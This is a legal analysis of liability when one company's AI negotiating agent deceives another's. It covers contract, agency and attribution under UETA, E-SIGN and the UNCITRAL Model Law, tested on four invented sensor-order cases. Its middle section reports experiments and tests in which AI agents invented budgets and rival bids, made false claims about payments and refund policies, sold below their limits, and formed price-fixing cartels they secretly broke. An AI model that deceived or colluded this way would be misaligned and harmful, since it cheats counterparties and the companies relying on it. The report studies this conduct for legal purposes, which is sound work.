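# Legal liability when one company's AI agent deceives another company's AI agent

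## The problem, the basic law, and four cases to test it on

Companies have begun to let AI agents buy and sell for them. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal and takes actions such as negotiating or ordering without a person approving each step. When both sides of a sale use one, the two agents can settle the terms before anyone at either company has read them. Sometimes one agent sends the other a false statement, and the other acts on it. The second company then has a worse deal than it would otherwise have had, and the legal questions are whether the deal binds it and who pays for the difference. Few statutes mention AI agents, so lawyers rely on contract, agency, fraud and consumer-protection law, which developed to govern dealings between people.

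### What an AI agent does in a sale

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent splits the job into steps (pick a place, search for rooms, stay within the budget, book). During the search, it may message the hotel's own agent, negotiate a price and take the room, with little or no human oversight.

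A company buying parts can do the same. The company that puts the agent to work on its own behalf is the deployer. It gives the agent a goal, some limits and the means to act, such as a purchasing account. The company on the other side of the deal is the counterparty, and the company that made the model or the agent product is the developer. One developer, Anthropic, ran a trial marketplace with its own models. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, published by Legal IT Insider, describes how the agents had to find possible matches, post listings, make and answer counter-offers and reach agreement in ordinary language, without a ready-made negotiation protocol.

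Unlike older automation, these agents use ordinary language. Businesses have exchanged computerised orders for decades through electronic data interchange, in which each message follows rules that people fixed beforehand. Holder and McDonald (2026), in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, point out that such an order traces back to a specific human instruction, while an AI agent can negotiate novel terms and reach results that nobody programmed. A standard electronic order has fields for quantity and price but no place for a story about a rival bidder, which an AI agent can write. An agent can also exceed its own limits. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an experiment in which a buyer's agent with $500 to spend on a phone paid $900 for it.

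Words like "lie" and "invent", when applied to a program, are shorthand for output with no basis in the agent's instructions or data. One of the hard questions is whether anything behind that output counts in law as an intention, which matters most in fraud.

### Why every claim runs between companies

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. In software, the word does not imply that relationship. Deborah DeMott, who drafted the American Law Institute's standard restatement of US agency law, argues that an AI agent is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and is not the common-law agent of either. Mik (2026) explains why in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's article. Agency is a consensual relationship between two persons. The agent owes the principal loyalty and is liable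 for losses it causes, so it needs its own assets. A program is not a person and owns nothing. Making it more sophisticated does not change that, because legislators decide what counts as a legal person.

English law has the same starting point. AI systems have no separate legal personality, as the Law Commission notes, so nobody can sue or prosecute them, and they cannot be parties to a contract. When two AI agents "make a deal", any resulting contract is between the two companies.

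Air Canada once argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian small-claims tribunal decided in 2024. The chatbot had told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but no such policy existed. The tribunal member called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable. California has since barred a similar argument by statute. According to a 2026 client alert from the law firm Baker McKenzie, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the system caused the harm autonomously, but may still contest causation and foreseeability.

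Incorporating an AI agent does not change the legal position much. In 2026 the ventures ClawBank and Shodai announced that two "incorporated" AI agents had negotiated and signed a contract, according to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian*. If someone forms a company around an agent, the company is the legal person and a claimant can sue it, though it may not have the money to pay a judgment.

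A company deceived by an AI agent cannot sue the agent, whereas a customer deceived by a human salesperson can often sue the salesperson as well as the employer. *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, by the US law firm Venable, explains that with software there is no independent legal actor to absorb or share the liability. The obvious defendant is the deployer, but Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the model maker, the cloud provider and the business that customised the agent among those who might carry part of the responsibility. The Law Commission also sees the opposite danger, a "liability gap" in which no person is liable for what an AI system did. It sensibly adds that the law already leaves some harm done by humans without a remedy, so a gap does not in itself prove that the law needs changing.

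### Agreement, and contracts that fail

Contract law is in some ways well suited to parties that have no thoughts. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia held that the reasonable meaning of a person's words and acts determines whether there is an agreement, whatever the person privately intended. The court ordered a couple to go through with the sale of their farm for $50,000, although the husband insisted he had been joking when he wrote out the agreement in a restaurant after several drinks.

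Lawyers call this the objective theory of agreement. English courts apply a similar test, which Holder and McDonald trace to *Smith v Hughes* (1871). If a reasonable business reader would take two agents' messages for an offer and an acceptance, the lack of a human decision at that moment does not obviously prevent a contract. Holder and McDonald think the test may cover such deals when the system works within parameters set by companies that intend to make contracts. They are less sure about a sale whose terms no person on either side has read. The Virginia court's statement of the rule also includes an exception, under which a party's hidden meaning counts if the other side knew of it. Applying that exception to two programs requires deciding what "knew" means for a program.

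An apparent contract may be void, meaning it never existed in law, or voidable, meaning it stays valid unless the wronged party chooses to cancel it. Rescission means cancelling a voidable contract and putting both sides back where they started. Misrepresentation, a false statement of fact that leads someone to make a contract, generally makes the contract voidable. A mistake can make a contract void or voidable, depending on the kind of mistake and the country.

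Whether a contract is void or voidable can decide who owns the goods. Suppose a buyer obtains parts under a defective contract and resells 2,000 of them to a third company, which pays a fair price and suspects nothing. If the first contract was void, the buyer never owned the parts, and the original seller can generally reclaim them from the third company. If it was only voidable and the seller had not yet cancelled it, the third company keeps the parts, and the seller must pursue the buyer for money.

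### The four questions in any dispute

Whatever the agents wrote to each other, the companies' lawyers will ask whether each company is bound by the deal, whether the deal can be undone, whether anyone owes damages, and whether a regulator can act.

Whether the company is bound depends on attribution, which means legally treating a program's act or statement as the company's own. Baker McKenzie explains that under the E-SIGN Act, a US federal statute from 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because software took part in forming it, so long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute leaves judges to decide when an action is attributable. This is difficult when an agent goes beyond its instructions, and according to Venable, US courts have yet to rule definitively on such cases.

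If the deal is binding, the losing company may want to escape it. The usual grounds are misrepresentation and unilateral mistake, an error by only one party. A unilateral mistake can undo a contract if the other party knew of it or, under some rules, should have known.

A deceived company may want to keep the goods and claim damages for its loss. Some claims need no proof of anyone's state of mind, but deceit, the civil wrong of fraud, requires the claimant to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. The Law Commission illustrates the difficulty of proving a company's state of mind with a related criminal offence. It imagines a company that hands all its correspondence with investors to an AI system, which learns that false statements bring in more agreements. No employee reads the messages before they go out. The prosecution would have to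 prove that the company knew of the false statements, or was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, and might well be unable to prove either.

A regulator acts under its own statute and does not need the victim to sue first. The remedies also differ from those in a private suit, because a regulator may fine a company or order it to change its conduct without returning any money to the counterparty.

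A company can lose on one of these questions and win on another. For example, it might be unable to cancel a contract but still be able to collect damages for the lie that led to it.

### One order for 10,000 sensors

The four cases below are invented and involve the same deal. A manufacturer of industrial sensors and a maker of factory equipment each use an AI agent to negotiate an order for 10,000 sensors. The seller's list price is $49 each, or $490,000 for the order. The seller has privately told its agent to accept no less than $42 per sensor, and the buyer has privately told its agent to pay no more than $50. Any price from $42 to $50 is therefore acceptable to both companies, and each $1 increase within that range shifts $10,000 from the buyer to the seller.

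Neither company told its agent to lie. No employee on either side reads the messages until the order has gone through.

In Case 1, the seller's agent writes that the sensors hold a safety certificate, which they do not. The buyer's agent accepts the list price of $49. Both agents have kept to their price limits, and the problem is the product. If the buyer cannot lawfully sell equipment containing uncertified sensors, its loss could be well over the $490,000 it paid.

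In Case 2, an agent lies about its company's bargaining position. In one version, the seller's agent invents a rival bid to push the price up. In the other, the buyer's agent invents a budget limit, well under its real ceiling of $50, to push the price down. The sensors are as described and the final price falls between $42 and $50, so each company gets a deal it had told its agent it could accept, but the deceived company gets a worse deal than it otherwise would have. If the rival bid raises the price from $45 to $48, for instance, the buyer pays $30,000 more. Human negotiators often bluff like this, which is part of what makes the case awkward.

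In Case 3, the buyer's agent claims that the buyer has a standing 30% discount with the seller. The buyer has no such discount, as the seller's own records would show. The seller's agent agrees anyway and applies the discount to the list price, which gives $34.30. That is $7.70 below the seller's floor, or $77,000 on the order. The buyer's agent has made a false statement and the seller's agent has breached its instructions, so each company can blame the other's software.

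In Case 4, the buyer's side makes no false statement. The seller's agent mistakenly quotes $4.90 instead of $49. The buyer's agent records the price in its log as a probable error and accepts without comment. The buyer is now due $490,000 worth of sensors for $49,000.

| | What goes wrong | Price per sensor | Order total | Order total against the seller's $420,000 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | False safety certificate | $49 | $490,000 | $70,000 above |
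| Case 2 | Invented rival bid or budget limit | $42 to $50 | $420,000 to $500,000 | At or above |
| Case 3 | False 30% discount | $34.30 | $343,000 | $77,000 below |
| Case 4 | Pricing slip, silent acceptance | $4.90 | $49,000 | $371,000 below |

### What the courts have decided so far

As of early December 2026 there appears to be no reported ruling, in any country, on one language-model agent deceiving another. The nearest decisions each differ from that situation in some way. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada's chatbot was dealing with a human customer. The security writer Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries, treating them as the company's own expression, but the audience there was also human. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit has ruled on AI agents too, but that case concerned hacking law, according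 to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). Singapore's *Quoine v B2C2* involved programs on both sides, but they were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input, and the dispute was about a pricing error. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce can the law of contract adapt* compares that case with *Moffatt* and notes that both defendants argued, for opposite purposes, that their program was more than a tool. Quoine wanted the program's knowledge to count as its user's, while Air Canada wanted to disown what its chatbot had told a customer. Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, and the contract scholar David Hoffman expect courts to decide the coming disputes with doctrines that were not designed for autonomous agents. In a paper summarised in AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they predict that the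 results will probably be costly, fragmented and hard to foresee. The association sells dispute resolution and so has an interest in making this prediction, but the few existing cases give little reason to doubt it.

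## What AI agents do when they bargain with each other

In Case 2, a buyer's agent invents a budget limit to push down the price of the sensors. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) reports similar behaviour in an experiment where two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times, with varied starting conditions and a cap on the number of rounds. The buyer's agent had instructions to keep costs low, keep the terms flexible and obtain the source code. The seller's agent had instructions to maximise revenue, protect its company's intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a contract template or a negotiating playbook. The agents cited budget ceilings they had made up and cost constraints that appeared nowhere in their objectives. All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds.

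Gervais and Nay call this kind of misrepresentation "a predictable byproduct" of agents that work out their own strategy. That is a strong conclusion for their evidence. They do not name the model that negotiated or say how many of the 100 sessions contained a false statement. Their list of misrepresentations also includes high opening offers and reciprocal concessions, which an agent can make without saying anything untrue. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, built the experiment, ran it and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can invent a budget without being told to, but it gives little indication of how often that happens.

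### Bluffs about budgets, costs and rival offers

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured honesty more carefully. Its agents haggled over groceries and other cheap goods. Each had a private limit, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would take. For up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time, and they had a deal once the buyer's price reached the seller's. Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself 80 times in each of four conditions, for 1,600 negotiations in all. In two of the conditions, one agent knew both limits and the other knew only its own.

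A separate model, GPT-5.2, used the transcripts to score how honest the better-informed agent was about its own limit, from 0 (outright lies) through 1 ("misleading but technically true") to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). The averages in those two conditions ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. In one example, a seller's agent that could have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a fair price. An average near 1 could come from a mix of outright lies and franker messages, so these scores do not show how often the agents lied. A second model that rescored the trials gave different scores but ranked the experiments in almost the same order.

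The agents that misled their counterparts gained little from doing so. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 sold to a copy of itself that did not know the seller's limit, the seller captured only 29% of the available gain and the buyer took 70%. The other four models showed the same pattern. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the opening offers. The uninformed agents opened aggressively, and in about two thirds of trials their first price was beyond the other side's real limit. The informed agents opened more softly and conceded more. A company suing over a bluff like this might prove that the other side's agent made a false statement but still struggle to show that it paid more as a result.

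Training can make the problem worse. The same researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewarding it for profit. The model struck better deals and became less honest. A company that trained its purchasing agent only to save money could get the same result, even if nobody there had mentioned honesty.

Some agents accept what other agents tell them. In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), the seller's cost was 22.4 and all three of the buyer's offers were above it, so the seller's agent could have gained from any of them. It told the buyer's agent the opposite. The buyer's agent then used this false claim in explaining its own later move, so the bluff reached the other side's reasoning, in the terms of Case 2.

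The invented rival bid also has a close parallel in a test by Andon Labs, an AI safety company that tries models out on business tasks. The agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It buys stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". Earlier models, including Opus 4.6 and 4.7, had behaved similarly, but Opus 4.8 had largely stopped. Claude Opus 5 then fabricated supplier bids too, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). A deployer that had tested its agent on Opus 4.8 could not safely assume that the next model would be as honest.

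Agents can also deceive without permission. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents whose instructions did not mention deception still deceived at a rate above 0.84 on a scale that ends at 1. Explicit permission to deceive raised the density of deception in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78 but did not improve its win rate. A deployer that leaves honesty out of its instructions has therefore not taken a neutral position.

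### False statements about goods and past dealings

Case 1, the false safety certificate, has less direct support. The nearest evidence is *Robber Bots*, a working paper by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, who worked with Andon Labs. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), twenty commercial models ran simulated vending businesses for a year, some alone and some in a shared market of four. Each began with $500 and an instruction to maximise profit. They received no instructions for or against cutting legal or ethical corners.

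Some agents refused refunds by telling customers that defects were normal product variation. Others invented company policies to avoid processing returns, whereas Air Canada's chatbot had misstated a policy in the customer's favour. The simulation charged agents for the computing they used, and their logs show that some stopped considering refunds carefully and dismissed most requests outright. The agents made their false statements about goods after the sale, to keep money they already had, while a false certificate persuades the buyer to agree to the sale.

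A firm refusal can be hard to distinguish from a false statement. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, uses a workable rule. An agent makes a false claim if it invents a fee, deadline, required step or system limitation that the company's policy does not support, even if the company was right to refuse a refund. Hard selling, such as steering the customer towards another option or persisting with an offer, does not count, and neither does leaving something out. Courts will not always draw the line in the same place, particularly on omissions.

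The largest count of false statements between agents comes from Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of the vending test, in which typically four agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years involving 13 models. A language model labelled each email, and ordinary code checked the emails' factual claims against the simulator's records. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. False claims made up about 65% of that group, or roughly one in twelve of all the emails.

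Very few of those claims resemble a false certificate. Of the false claims, 84.5% were about past actions, such as a payment the sender had not made or products it had not handed over. Neither this study nor the Gazette's account of *Robber Bots* reports a seller's agent inventing a product feature to close a sale. An agent that makes up a return policy could presumably make up a certificate, but that is an inference.

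### Bad deals without a lie

A company can also lose money to another company's agent when nobody has said anything false. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 real products, from electronics to houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against all nine, at five budget levels, so each pairing produced 250 negotiations. The researchers instructed buyers' agents to reject any price over budget and sellers' agents to reject any price below wholesale cost.

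Both kinds of agent sometimes broke those limits. Buyers' agents went over budget at rates from 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Sellers' agents sold below cost at rates from 0.3% for o4-mini to 7.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, which reached almost 18.5% when the buyer's budget was lowest. The researchers had set that budget below cost to see whether agents would walk away. No agent went over budget when the budget was at or above the retail price, but some paid more than the list price. Often, the seller's agent asked what the buyer could spend, and the buyer's agent answered despite instructions not to reveal its budget unless necessary. The seller's agent then based its price on that figure.

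These models are now old, and stronger ones broke their limits less often. But in *Who Should Know What?*, published in November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 still tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, even though it knew its own cost or valuation. In Case 3, the seller's agent accepts $34.30 for sensors with a floor of $42. The buyer's false claim of a discount may have caused that concession, but the experiments show that an agent can sell below its floor without a false claim.

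Zhu and colleagues also measured the cost of using the weaker agent. Compared with a baseline in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, weaker buyers facing DeepSeek-R1 paid 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. On the $490,000 sensor order, a 2% overpayment would come to $9,800.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a similar gap with real goods, in the marketplace outlined in the first section. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded without consulting them again. In the market whose deals the company honoured, agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison, and in two of them each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on the smaller Claude Haiku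 4.5.

For the same item, an Opus seller obtained $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one pair of markets, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. Participants did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant the deal was fair.

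The price alone may not show whether an agent was deceived. A buyer that discovers it overpaid may suspect a lie when its agent was simply outmatched, and contract law does not generally protect a company from having a weaker negotiator. Conversely, a company whose agent was deceived may see nothing wrong with the price.

The Arena runs include rougher tactics, some involving false statements. According to Futurism, a technology news site, Claude Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied having done so. The denial was false, but the rivals had already taken the bad advice by then. The model also sold chocolate bars to desperate rivals at a steep markup, which was opportunistic, but a human trader would probably face no penalty for it.

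Agents also fixed prices. In the Harvard research, three of them formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one discovered another undercutting it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Claude Opus 5 later signed price-fixing agreements while secretly lowering its own prices, and broke 11 agreements in all. The cartels themselves are a matter for competition law, but promising to hold a price while cutting it is closer to this report's subject, because the promise misstates what the agent is doing.

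### Telling a lie from a mistake

Language models also make false statements that serve no strategy. In Project Deal, an agent arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog apologised for a slow reply and falsely said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human chatting online. The detail won no concession and harmed nobody, so it counts here as an error, meaning a made-up fact with no strategic role. An invented quote from a rival, by contrast, gives the supplier a reason to lower its price.

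The best outward sign that an agent's false statement was strategic is that it helped the agent's side, but this does not settle every case. Suppose the instructions for a buyer's agent mention no budget, and the seller's agent asks for one. A model that tends to fill gaps with plausible figures may supply a number, and any low number will help the buyer. The false statement would look the same whether it came from strategy or from gap-filling. Some of the invented ceilings that Gervais and Nay report could be of this kind.

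Li and colleagues tried to determine whether agents' false claims came from poor record-keeping or misrepresentation. The agents could have checked all 137 false payment claims against a bank ledger, and in 73% of these cases the agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. No tool recorded product transfers, so false claims about them could have come from either.

Agents kept 56.9% of the promises to send money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 31.5% of those in ordinary emails. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that agents simply say things they cannot carry out, though only 58 of the promises came from misaligned emails.

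The researchers also had a model read summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of intent. Among 131 emails with false factual claims, it found none in which the reasoning confirmed an intention to mislead. Two other models, reading the same summaries, found four in 127 and five in 105. Confirmed intent appeared mostly in the price-fixing emails. Yet the first model also found 69 emails that looked innocent but whose reasoning showed knowing misrepresentation. The summaries omit part of the reasoning, so these counts are minimums.

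Soltes is much more confident. He told the Harvard Gazette that the misconduct he saw, such as withheld refunds and price-fixing, "was not an accident" and that the agents acted deliberately to raise profits. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since both teams drew on Arena data and both found that the agents fixed prices on purpose. For ordinary false claims about payments and deliveries, the counts from Li and colleagues are better evidence, but they don't establish intent. A court would need an agent's logs to determine whether its false statement was strategic, and even those might not be enough.

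### How far the results carry over to live commerce

Nearly all of these results come from simulations with no real money at stake. They may overstate how much agents would deceive in real deals, because some of the models reportedly detected that the Vending-Bench business was simulated, and a model that detects a game may treat deception as part of it. The results could also understate deception, because a real company may train its agent harder on profit than any of these researchers except Miceli-Barone and colleagues did.

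The instructions matter too. The vending agents had to make money and had no rules of conduct, whereas a cautious deployer would write some. The studies of existing models provide little evidence of how well such rules work. Project Deal involved real goods, but its participants were colleagues trading household items, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes real businesses run by AI agents, but they are far from industrial procurement. They are seven physical vending machines in company offices, where agents choose the stock, the prices and the suppliers.

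None of these figures is a reliable estimate of how often one company's purchasing agent lies to another company's sales agent. Language models did most of the scoring, and Li and colleagues checked their email classifier against only 50 emails, which one of the researchers had labelled. The classifier caught 57% of the misaligned emails in that sample, although the later check against the simulator's records catches some that it misses. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, another well-known simulation, does not provide a reliable estimate either because, as Li and colleagues note, it scores the outcome of each transaction rather than the content of the messages.

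### What a deployer could foresee

The experiments are more useful for deciding whether a company that deploys a negotiating agent could have foreseen that the agent would lie. Gervais and Nay, who treat legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a fact about minds, argue that companies increasingly could. In their discussion of criminal recklessness, they say that evidence that agents invent constraints does not make every deployment reckless, but does make it harder for deployers to plead ignorance. They add that if a company declines to test an opaque system when tests are available, a court may infer that it knew of the risk.

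Negligence depends on what a reasonable company should have known, while recklessness, under one definition, requires that the company actually knew of the risk and went ahead anyway. Published studies therefore help a claimant prove negligence much more than recklessness. A purchasing manager who has never heard of Vending-Bench is not aware of its results merely because they are public. An internal test report showing that the company's own agent invented rival bids would be far stronger evidence of awareness.

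Foreseeability also depends on the kind of lie. After these experiments, a deployer would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen an agent inventing a budget or a rival quote. A false safety certificate is easier to defend as unexpected, at least until someone documents an agent inventing one. The choice of model also matters. The share of misaligned emails in the Arena ranged from 3.5% for one model to 38.1% for another. More capable models were neither more nor less likely to send such emails, so choosing a more capable model is not in itself a precaution.

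A deployer might argue in its defence that it relied on the developer. On 25 July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Reports of the model's conduct in the vending simulations followed within days. A company that adopted the model because of Anthropic's statement would have a fair argument, but a weaker one once the reports were public.

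The deceived company has access to the same evidence. If a buyer should know that its own agent may bluff, it should also know that the seller's agent may. In the Arena, an agent's odds of sending back a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high when it had recently received one, though it is not possible to tell from the data whether the first email caused the second. A company that complains of a lie may therefore find, once both sides disclose their logs, that its own agent lied too.

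## When an agent's acts and statements count as the company's own

A company that regrets a deal its AI agent made may argue that the deal was not its own act because no employee wrote or read the messages. Legislators dealt with much of that argument about 25 years ago, in statutes that are still in force. Most of the programs they had in mind were ordering systems with fixed rules, but the wording is broad enough to cover AI agents. For false statements, courts can reach a similar result without a statute, as a Canadian tribunal did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

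### The American statutes

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for the states to adopt. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. Two companies that set software to negotiate with each other leave little doubt that they have agreed.

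Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can start or answer a transaction "without review or action by an individual". Both agents in the sensor deal fit this definition. The official comments, which explain the text but are not enacted law, describe an electronic agent as a machine and a tool. They reason that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own".

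Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", and the comments count the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. The rule is meant to ensure that a record is attributed to the person operating or programming the machine, not to the machine itself. In the comments' example, a company's computer issues a purchase order in the company's name when it receives certain stock figures.

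The section covers more than offers and acceptances. A record is any stored information that can be retrieved in readable form, so the message in Case 1 claiming a safety certificate is a record and counts as the seller's. The buyer would still have to prove that the message came from the seller's system. It may do so "in any manner", including by showing that a security procedure worked, which could rebut a claim that a hacker sent the message.

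Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". According to the comments, this defeats any claim that a contract fails because no human intended it at the moment of agreement, since the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Ordinary contract law still determines the terms. If the sensor agents' messages were too vague to amount to an offer and an acceptance, section 14 would not make them a contract.

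The drafters assumed that an electronic agent could do only what its preset programming allowed. But in 1999 they thought programs could conceivably come to "act autonomously, and not just automatically" while the statute was still in use. They quoted a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison about computers that learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves. If that happened, they said, courts could read the definition of an electronic agent to take account of these new abilities.

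Language-model agents do not match that description exactly. A model in ordinary use does not rewrite its own program while it bargains, although nobody scripts its messages either. This mismatch should matter little to a court, because the enacted definition depends on the absence of human review and does not require fixed rules. The comment on learning programs leaves a harder problem, because it concerns only the definition. The drafters based a company's responsibility on the tool's lack of a will, and they did not explain whether that reasoning would still apply if tools became autonomous. A deployer could try to use this gap as a defence, but the defence would be weak, since the deployer still chose to put the agent to work and the agent cannot be a party to the contract in the deployer's place.

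The federal E-SIGN Act has similar rules for interstate and foreign commerce. It protects contracts made through electronic agents only if the agents' actions are "legally attributable" to the person to be bound. This condition is in section 101(h) of the Act, codified as section 7001(h) in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. The Act also preserves other law on the parties' rights and obligations, except rules requiring paper, signatures or writing. A state that adopts the official text of UETA may apply it in place of the federal rule, so the E-SIGN condition probably matters most in New York, which has not adopted UETA.

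The two statutes can lead to different results when an agent exceeds its instructions. In Case 3, the seller's agent accepts $34.30 for sensors it was instructed not to sell below $42. Under the drafters' reasoning about tools, the sale is the seller's act, because the seller answers for what its tool does. The seller could reply that the example in the comments is of a computer ordering within set parameters, and that section 9 was not meant to change the existing law of attribution. It could also argue under E-SIGN that an unauthorised concession is not "legally attributable" to it. Neither statute resolves the separate dispute over whether limits on a human agent's authority apply to software.

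### The UN's model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts texts that countries can enact as their own law. It adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all countries that December. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide to each article.

The Model Law binds judges only in countries whose legislatures have enacted it, though it may persuade judges elsewhere. UNCITRAL (2026) lists enactments of its texts by country in a status table, most recently dated 1 September 2026, and a company should check the table for the country whose law governs its contract. Some countries, including Singapore, are already party to the Electronic Communications Convention of 2005, a treaty with an earlier and narrower rule recognising contracts made by automated systems.

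The Model Law's definition avoids the difficulty that UETA's drafters left to the courts. It covers both deterministic and non-deterministic automated systems. According to the guide, a system is non-deterministic if nobody can predict its output in a particular case except within a range of probabilities. UNCITRAL avoided the word "autonomous" because it might suggest that a system has a will of its own.

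Article 5 protects a contract from challenge "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in forming it. The same protection applies to each "action" of a system. Under the guide, an action includes any statement, demand or notice the system makes, whether during negotiations or at the end. An invented rival bid, as in Case 2, is therefore an action that the law can attribute to a company.

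Article 7 deals with attribution in four steps. First, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action a message is, that procedure applies. They might have agreed to it in a framework contract or by accepting a trading platform's rules. The sensor companies could agree that an order counts as the buyer's only if it carries the buyer's digital signature.

Without such a procedure, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide lists factors that may help to identify that person:

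- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating limits
- who benefited from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- the customs of the trade and the parties' past dealings

Suppose the buyer rents its agent from a software company that runs the agent on its own servers. The buyer assigned the agent to buy sensors, set the $50 ceiling and receives the goods. The agent's messages therefore count as the buyer's, even if nobody at the buyer knew what the agent was writing. The buyer may still have a claim against the software company, but the Model Law leaves that claim to other law.

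A company cannot escape attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". The seller in Case 3 therefore could not disown the $34.30 sale merely by proving that it did not expect the price. It would have to rely on another rule, such as the law of mistake.

Article 7 does not change any other rule on the legal consequences of attribution. The guide distinguishes attribution, which identifies the person behind an output, from liability, which concerns what that person owes as a result. Establishing attribution is usually a preliminary step towards establishing liability.

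UNCITRAL's working group also discussed a rule for determining what a company intends or knows when its system acts without review. One suggestion was to consider the system's design and the circumstances in which the company deployed it. UNCITRAL left the rule out because legal requirements about states of mind vary widely, and decided that judges should identify the relevant factors case by case. This is a serious omission for a deceived company, which can show whose statement it received but has no help from the Model Law in showing that anyone knew the statement was false.

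### Article 8 and the unexpected action

Article 8 gives a company limited protection when its system does something the company did not foresee. The article is optional, and UNCITRAL printed it in square brackets with a footnote offering it to states that want a specific rule on unexpected actions. According to the guide, the drafters thought a special rule was unnecessary and might interfere with domestic contract law, but some countries could find one useful.

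Where article 8 is in force, and unless the parties have agreed otherwise, one party may not rely on an action of the other's system if two conditions are both met in the light of all the circumstances:

- The party whose system acted "could not reasonably have expected the action".
- The other party "knew or could reasonably be expected to have known" that the first party did not expect it.

Case 4, with its $4.90 quote for a $49 sensor, comes closest to meeting both conditions. A reasonable buyer would recognise that the seller did not expect a price 90% below list, which is enough to meet the second condition. A court applying article 8 would therefore not have to decide whether the buyer "knew" of an error recorded only in its agent's log.

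The first condition depends on what the seller could reasonably have expected, and the guide treats information about a system's design and operation as potentially relevant. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, some selling agents accepted prices below cost. As researchers publish more such results, it becomes harder for companies that use selling agents to argue that they could not have expected a bad sale, which weakens their protection. A mistaken sale at one tenth of the price is still easier to defend as unexpected than a sale slightly below the minimum price.

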